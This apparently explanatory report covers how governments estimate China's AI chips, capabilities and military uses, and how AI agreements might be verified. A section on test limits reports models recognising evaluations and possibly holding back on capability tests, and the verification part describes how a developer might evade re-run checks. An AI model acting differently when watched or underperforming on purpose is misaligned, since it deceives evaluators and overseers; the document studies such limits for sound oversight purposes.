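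Epoch AI assigns every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The assumption is sensible, but any error in the estimate of Huawei's output becomes an error in the estimate of China's stock. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors, and a foreign government can compare those reports with what Nvidia's customers say they spent, but it has much less to compare with Huawei's figures. An agreement could resolve this uncertainty by putting inspectors in Chinese chip factories, but a government working alone would have to estimate domestic production as a range.

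### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country and sending its data over the internet. The chip is then recorded as the property of the foreign data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted exports to China. Data centres there could apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether renting out computing power counted as such an export.

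Customs records can help show where chips go. Epoch AI began publishing estimates based on them in October 2026 (listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*). In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But import records identify the importer rather than the data centre's tenant.

The US Commerce Department tried to close this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau, which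 administers the department's export controls, will decide applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips that have already been sold. If a data centre starts to provide such a service with them, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were providing one before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this second requirement if the reporting conditions are met. The rule also tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

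"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of a chip's peak speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. On the assumptions of Illustration 1, that many chips would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵. A customer could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without passing the limit. Training one model across those sites would require connecting them, which might make them count as linked, but separate copies of a finished model could run without a connection.

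Reports give different dates for the rule because it came out in stages. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, is dated Sunday 15 November and says the Bureau released the rule "today". (US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The Bureau filed the text for public inspection on Monday 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, published it.

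How well the rule works will depend largely on what suppliers can learn about data centres' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new provisions that require suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If a centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. This could produce evidence about customers that sales figures don't contain, though a customer that hides its ownership well might still pass the checks.

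The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier Bureau advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it once doubted that they already covered it.

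### An owner is not a user

Even a perfect register of chip owners would leave most questions about use unanswered. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use to train and run their models from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them. Google uses its quarter of the world's capacity for its own AI laboratory, its advertising and search products, and outside customers. Epoch AI cannot say which of these three uses is the largest for the biggest technology companies as a group. It now publishes separate estimates of use, but they cover only five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

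The Chinese total has the same gap. It counts chips sold to companies based in China but doesn't show whether the government owns or uses them. If a military laboratory rented capacity from a commercial Chinese cloud, the total would not change.

Under an exemption in the US rule, a data centre needs no licence to run a Chinese company's commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. Yet Epoch AI notes that many recommender systems now use large transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The operator could switch the same chips from one use to the other without buying or moving anything. To check that the company was running only a recommender system, an inspector would need the operator's records or a way to monitor the chips.

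## Judging what a foreign programme can do and what it is for

Analysts can learn little from buildings and chips about how good a foreign programme's models are or what they are for. They instead test the models that foreign companies release, study what a foreign military tries to buy and what its researchers publish, and listen to people who have worked inside the programme.

### Testing released models

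The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models for the American government. In July 2026 it and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and must write an attack for each. The score depends on how far the attack gets, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

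The other test simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable models. The simulated network has no defenders, so this result shows only that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly protected network once someone has given it a way in.

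UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, because its hosting allowed only a few tests. Small differences in score may also mean little. GLM-5.2, an older Chinese model, scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint study but 21.4% in a CAISI evaluation two weeks earlier.

Evaluators have more control when they hold the weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check their setup. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved writing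 attack code.

To compare models that take many different tests, CAISI adapts a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, that scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed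 about 61% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. Much of the gap between these estimates comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
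| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Private tests are harder to game because a developer can tune a model to public ones, or the answers can end up in its training data. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to private tests or hidden answers in October 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader similarly grew, from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index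 v5 基准上线*. The company had also given more weight to practical, multi-step tasks, which probably explains some of the change.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Kimi K3's one complete network attack proves that Moonshot can build a model capable of it. The failures prove much less, because another tester might get better results from the same model. GLM-5.2, for instance, scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also left every model's trained-in refusals active, though a military user with the weights could remove them.

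A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models rarely showed that they recognised tests until recently, but had nearly caught up with American models by June. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Recognising a test matters most when the test measures how a model behaves, but it could also lower a capability score if the model held back.

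Developers sometimes weaken a model before releasing it. When Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model in October, it deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A test of that model would show what Moonshot was willing to release, and Moonshot may well be able to do more. CAISI's eight-month figure is likewise based only on published models, so it would not change if either country had a much better model in private.

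An accurate test of a model's current capabilities can be a poor guide to its developer's future progress. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) summarises the accusation). A distilled model has the capabilities it shows in tests, but its developer might progress more slowly without access to the original. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November, suggests that tighter controls on distillation and chip rental could widen the gap between Chinese and American models from between three and six months to as much as nine, though the nine-month figure is a projection.

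It also matters who runs the tests. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model still reported how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (CAISI (2025)). In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings and that officials had blocked some of its assessments. He also complained that two directors had left within four months (Khanna (2026)). None of this shows that the capability scores are wrong. Outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, but they have to trust CAISI's PortBench results.

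### What a military asks for

Public purchasing documents give a direct view of what a military wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests from a larger collection, then translated them with a language model. They read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

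The requests are surprisingly explicit. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events, track ships and submarines, or produce and detect deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system.

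The study's count of 9,000 "AI-related" requests includes virtual reality and factory automation but omits classified purchases. The study doesn't break the count down by military task because many requests are too vague to categorise. The documents are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite individual requests, so other researchers can't easily check the quotations.

In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, described their continuing work on documents from the past three years. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports requests for commercial DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek models. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that could connect to DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". In May, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for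 research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A purchasing notice can reveal activity this small, which a search for data centres would miss.

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is deploying these models, and they use this to argue for tighter export controls. The documents they describe are stronger evidence of demand than of use, because a unit may cancel a request or receive a system that doesn't work. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell how much American hardware the PLA uses or make comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI.

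Contract awards are better evidence, because a supplier has at least agreed to deliver something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations and, according to the study's executive summary, only 338 of them won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead, but the researchers also found many newer suppliers.

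Other searches have found the same interest in DeepSeek, though their counts differ. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* refers to dozens of documents in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters saw a dozen such tenders that year and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. The true number could be higher than either count, because a tender may not name the model the supplier will use.

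In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute applied to patent a method of training a military language model on satellite images, intercepted signals, reports from human sources and other intelligence. Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, treats such applications as evidence that the PLA has designed these systems. They are weaker evidence that anyone uses the systems, because an inventor can patent a design without building it.

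### The 2024 Llama reports

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military use. The main evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had further trained an early version of Llama, with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

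The paper established that people working for the PLA had obtained Llama, retrained it and wanted to use it for military intelligence. Meta said any PLA use was unauthorised and broke its rules, which prohibit military applications, but its licence had not stopped them and it had no way to withdraw the model.

The ChatBIT paper did not establish that the model worked well. The researchers claimed that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service. The paper could have described a serious prototype or an academic exercise. Llama was also an old model by then, and many others could replace it.

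*Illustration 5: how little calculation the adaptation needed.* A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Suppose that each dialogue record has 500 tokens and the researchers went through them once. The total is

6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need less than three hours, though the job might have to be spread over several chips to fit in memory. No method of finding data centres could detect such a job. Foreign analysts learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper.

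Later evidence makes military interest in foreign models clearer. In June 2025, Recorded Future judged that the foreign models used in Chinese military intelligence work "very likely" included some from Meta. But purchasing documents from 2025 mostly name Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. If the PLA can now get a better Chinese model, denying it Llama would make little difference. None of this evidence establishes that ChatBIT entered service.

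### Why civilian and military work look alike

ChatBIT's makers could start from Llama because a general model already has most of the skills an intelligence office needs, such as translating, summarising and answering questions about documents. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. An airline or a news agency might order nearly the same system.

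Civilian and military AI work also share staff, for similar reasons. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the PLA to buy from civilian companies and universities. An engineer who improves a model's coding for paying customers also improves it for a military unit that downloads it, and may not know the unit exists. A commercial data centre can serve civilian and military customers on the same chips.

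Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, recalls that the CIA was already worrying about Soviet artificial intelligence in 1964. One system it noted used machine learning to assess burns quickly, which would be useful both in a city hospital and in a war with many casualties. To tell which use was intended, an analyst would have needed to know who paid for the system and where its owners planned to install it.

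### What insiders can add

Someone inside a programme may know what it is for. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and revealed that Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was running a huge biological weapons programme. Western agencies had suspected such work but could not have learned its purpose by looking at the laboratories from outside.

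Few people are in a position to report on a foreign AI programme from the inside, and fewer are willing. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, thinks the AI field may produce unusual sources because many people in it have doubts about their own work. Some may care more about the dangers of AI than about which country wins. But he warns that intelligence officers without basic training in AI may fail to recognise valuable information. An insider who knows one project well may also be wrong about a neighbouring one, or may have left before their own project's purpose changed.

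Some sources invent what they report, for money or to keep an agency interested, and some work for the other side. In the past, fabricators usually needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing false photographs and documents. Mulligan points out that they can now do this with AI, which also gives them a steady supply of plausible details.

The best-known recent fabricator is an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American agencies relied on German summaries of his statements, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Inspectors found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

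*Illustration 6: one insider's report.* Suppose an agency puts the chance that a laboratory has a secret weapons project at 10%. If the project exists, there is a 20% chance that an insider will report it. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that someone will report it anyway, by mistake or on purpose. After one report, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.02 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 31%.

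The report triples the probability to 31%, so the project still probably doesn't exist. A second, independent source with the same error rates would raise the probability to 64%. If the second source had only heard the story from the first, the probability would stay at 31%.

### Overestimating an opponent

An agency that fears missing a threat can also see one that isn't there. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts knew that it could build such missiles but not how many it was building. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of mass-producing them. In February 1960, a US intelligence estimate projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought the number would be higher. After the first spy satellites returned photographs, a new estimate in September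 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, which was probably still too high.

The analysts had treated what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. Qian finds comparable mistakes in American views of Chinese AI, where people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. For instance, a PLA request for a system that controls 80 aircraft is an ambition, a stock of chips is a resource, and one impressive model is an example.

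The day after Kimi K3's release, White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, partly because the model had come first in a ranking of website-building skills (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best American models in cyberattacks. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Sacks was right about the website-building result, but it was a narrow basis for judging the whole race. He also opposes heavy regulation of AI, and a close race supports his argument against it.

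Overestimates can justify an arms build-up or lead a government to drop safety measures it thinks it has no time for. But assuming that every alarm is false would be no safer. In the years after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were often too low.

### Stating confidence

Intelligence analysts have rules for expressing such uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard, defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. If Recorded Future used "very likely" in this sense, it accepted at least a one-in-twenty chance that it was wrong about Meta's models.

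The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks something is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. An analyst with almost no information might put the chance of a secret programme at 50%, with low confidence. Another might give the same figure after years of detailed but conflicting reports. A policymaker should treat these estimates differently, because a little more intelligence collection could change the first one a great deal.

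An assessment can state high confidence and still rest on bad evidence. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. A presidential commission later found that they were wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Showing how much of the biological case depended on an informant code-named Curveball would have helped.

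Analysts of Chinese military AI need to judge interest, use and effect separately. They can say with high confidence that PLA units want tools built on DeepSeek's models, because several groups of researchers have read the units' requests for them. Some units probably use such tools, but confidence in that should be moderate because the public evidence is mostly requests and contracts. These documents can't show whether the tools have made the PLA more effective.

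## Verification by agreement and the secrets it exposes

A state that agrees to inspection can supply evidence that outsiders can't collect themselves. It can declare what it is training, let inspectors into its data centres and give them samples of the work to check. The inspectors can then test a specific claim, which is easier than testing a suspicion about a whole country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work produced the declared models, that those models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which excludes a job as small as retraining Llama for ChatBIT.

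### One declared training run

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Developers must declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it starts, and must let a joint body monitor it. Both countries can keep building more capable models, but each gets warning of what the other is doing.

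*Illustration 7: checking one run.* Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips. Under the assumptions of Illustration 1, the run takes 58 days.

The check begins with a register of chips compiled from factory records and owners' reports. Before the run starts, inspectors visit the data centre, compare the chips in the racks with the register and look at how the cables connect them.

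Security features already common on AI chips could help at this stage. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing prevents a machine's operator from reading a program or its data while the program runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips also save occasional snapshots of the weights they are processing, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites Shavit's work as a sign that checks built into chips may be feasible, though they need more research.

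During the run, power meters show how hard the chips are working but not what they are working on. In 100 days the same 10,000 chips could do 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the meters show them busy for all 100 days, the declared run accounts for only 58 of them. The other 42 days would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a second run above the threshold.

The developer might reply that the declared run went slowly and needed all 100 days. The chips would then have averaged 23% of their peak speed instead of 40%. To judge this excuse, inspectors need to know how fast such a run should go and how much power it should draw. The RAND researchers list that estimate among the unsolved problems.

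Network taps give more detail. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a tap inside the building copies this traffic, which signals intelligence from outside would miss. Analysts can then look for traffic that the declared job doesn't explain. Proving that the chips ran only the declared job is harder, and nobody has yet shown how to do it reliably.

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves the weights at intervals, together with the code and data it used between saves. Inspectors pick intervals at random, start from the saved weights and repeat the training on computers that both sides trust. If the record is accurate, they should get the next set of saved weights.

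Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If inspectors re-run 60, the chance that they miss every false one is about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%.

They therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the developer while repeating only 6% of the original calculation. But if the developer has falsified a single interval, the sample has only a 6% chance of including it. Re-running is thus much more likely to expose a largely invented record than to find one small batch of forbidden data.

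Even without cheating, two runs of the same computation may not match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, and a developer could try to hide a change within the allowance. It could also design code and data to pass a partial re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for tests that would detect such tricks.

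If the agreement limits a model's capabilities, inspectors also test the finished weights. They can interview the technicians and offer staff a confidential way to report a violation. A developer that falsified thousands of hours of records would probably need several people to keep quiet.

If the register, meters, traffic and repeated intervals all fit the declaration, the joint body can report that this run complied. If they don't, it asks for more access. Under the proposal in War on the Rocks, the two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. They would also need a rule for refusals, since a developer with something to hide might turn the inspectors away. In nuclear non-proliferation, other governments can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, and the RAND researchers suggest the same for AI.

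A finding of compliance would apply only to the declared data centre. The developer could pass every check there and still have a second cluster elsewhere, so the search for hidden sites would have to continue.

### Which parts exist

The RAND researchers group these methods into six layers. They think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance alone, so using several together would allow for some of them failing. The table gives their view of the gaps in 2025.

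| Layer | Already available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some versions of secure boot and confidential computing | Designs that outside experts have thoroughly vetted; a way to confirm that a chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Possibly some existing equipment | Devices suited to AI clusters; analysis that can rule out hidden work |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | Ordinary power meters | Tamper-proof server cases; good estimates of expected power; tests for faked code and data |
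| Whistleblower programmes | Simple to set up, with precedents | Evidence that they work when a violator chooses its staff for loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple to set up, with precedents | Evidence that interviewers can recognise practised liars |
| National intelligence | In use | Findings that other countries can check |

Re-running also needs small clusters of trusted computers that both sides can guard, and these don't exist yet. Until researchers make substantial progress on the missing parts, a determined state could probably get around all the technical layers. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

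The researchers describe the six layers as "largely independent", which is plausible for layers such as a power meter and a whistleblower. It is less plausible if a government makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and vets everyone who works in them, because it could then weaken several layers at once. The paper draws on published work, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis. It had not been formally peer reviewed, and it reports no test against people trying to cheat.

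Harack, Trager and colleagues give a rough timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report. They judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects AI emergencies, their answers are "no" today and "maybe" after five years. They rate verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years. Weapons move around, and armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine the software inside them.

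Harack and colleagues make their forecast for data centres despite assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. But their proposal would require new monitoring hardware in data centres, and the five years begin only when governments decide to pay for it.

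### The nuclear record

Governments have more than 50 years of experience with nuclear arms control inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews how well those inspections worked in three kinds of agreement.

| Agreements | Main methods | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation treaties | Declarations of nuclear material, regular inspections, tips from intelligence agencies | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections under "Additional Protocols", which make it easier to visit suspect sites |
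| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Satellites, declarations, on-site inspections, radar tracking of missile tests | The INF, START and New START treaties |
| Nuclear test bans | Sensors that pick up sound waves, ground tremors and particles in the air | A network of about 300 stations |

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, such as developing a banned type of missile, and inspectors or sensors detected all of them. This record is good, but it covers few attempts. If there had been three, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have had a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. The record also excludes any violation that nobody noticed.

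Earlier systems did worse. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The weapons programmes behind these hidden sites all became known or ended before they produced a weapon. The Iraqi case persuaded policymakers to greatly strengthen the inspections.

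An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Baker is still fairly optimistic, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to both. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could extend quickly. The risk is that they will extend it only after a near miss, as they did with nuclear inspections after Iraq.

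### How much inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Uranium is unusually easy to track because it is relatively rare and gives off radiation. Chips are more common, don't give off radiation, and are used in many more industries. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that such differences affect arms control through two factors: how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of society. War on the Rocks applies their theory to AI.

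A state can check an agreement from a distance if military use is easy to distinguish. Otherwise, inspectors have to go inside, and what else they see there depends on integration. They learn little beyond what they came to check in a plant with a single purpose, but in one that serves many industries they may come across trade secrets and military work that the agreement doesn't cover.

Missile silos are among the easiest cases for verification. They are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. Biotechnology is among the hardest, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the building around it could expose a company's secret processes. Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain why the treaty banning biological weapons has no standing inspection system, although disputes over export controls and other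 matters also held up negotiations to create one.

Large AI data centres fall between the two. Satellites can detect them, as they can silos, but can't show whether a cluster is doing commercial work, intelligence analysis or military research. By this reasoning, the amount of computation in a large training run should be much easier to verify than the use of the finished model. Consistent with this, Harack and colleagues are far more hopeful about data centres than about weapons.

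### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would have required inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

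*Illustration 8: the effect of four more inspections a year.* Suppose there are 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three inspections have a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 10% chance. If the state carries out one secret test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one is about 20% with three inspections a year and 41% with seven.

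Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Still, neither number would have given certainty, and a seismologist could not have said what chance of detection was enough. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Each extra visit also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

The article argues that this trade-off will be worse for AI. Someone who monitors a training run could learn how quickly a country can bring its computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support secret work. Even a series of brief reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and an analyst could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and publications to estimate when its next model will be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what better AI tools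 might extract from the same records years later.

Governments could respond by sharing less, but this leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections. Better monitoring tools may not break this cycle, because they also reveal more secrets in the data.

The 1963 dispute shows that two governments can agree on the aim of a treaty and still fail to agree on how much inspection it needs, although in that case they also disagreed about procedures and wording. It is weaker evidence that better technology makes the problem worse. Governments have mostly monitored the later test bans from a distance, and Baker found no clear violations of them. Better sensors gave more assurance without exposing many more secrets, because a tremor recorded abroad reveals little beyond the explosion or earthquake that caused it.

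Data centre records contain much more than inspectors need, so the argument holds for AI only as far as inspectors can get their answer without seeing the rest. War on the Rocks calls this "filterability" and adds that the inspected state must be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It is still a conjecture that this can be done against a government's best spies.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

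Harack and colleagues propose a data centre shared by both governments. Experts from each side examine and verify the building, chips and software before any secrets enter. A developer then sends in its encrypted model, code and data. The computers carry out the agreed check, such as repeating a sample of the training, and release only the result.

An inspector can confirm that the model in the shared centre has the same weights as the one in use elsewhere, without seeing either set, by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

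This would address much of the worry about stolen models if both sides trusted the equipment. That could be difficult, because American companies design many of the leading chips and Chinese officials might suspect a backdoor. American officials could suspect the same of Huawei's chips. To check, experts would have to compare a finished chip's circuits with its published design, which the RAND researchers list as an unsolved problem.

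Encryption also doesn't hide how often a developer asks for checks or how large its runs are. The two governments could exchange summaries every three months instead of reporting each run, which would reveal less about a laboratory's schedule. But the 58-day run in Illustration 7 could then end before the other side heard of it, and that agreement was meant to give warning.

States may accept some exposure. Nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker concludes that revealing the locations of data centres need not be a greater obstacle. But governments made these nuclear disclosures because they feared nuclear war, and AI security was a lower priority for most of them when Baker wrote in 2023.

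Both governments also have to want the agreement. War on the Rocks assumes that each would rather have warning than be able to surprise the other. A country that expected even a temporary lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would have good reason to refuse.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

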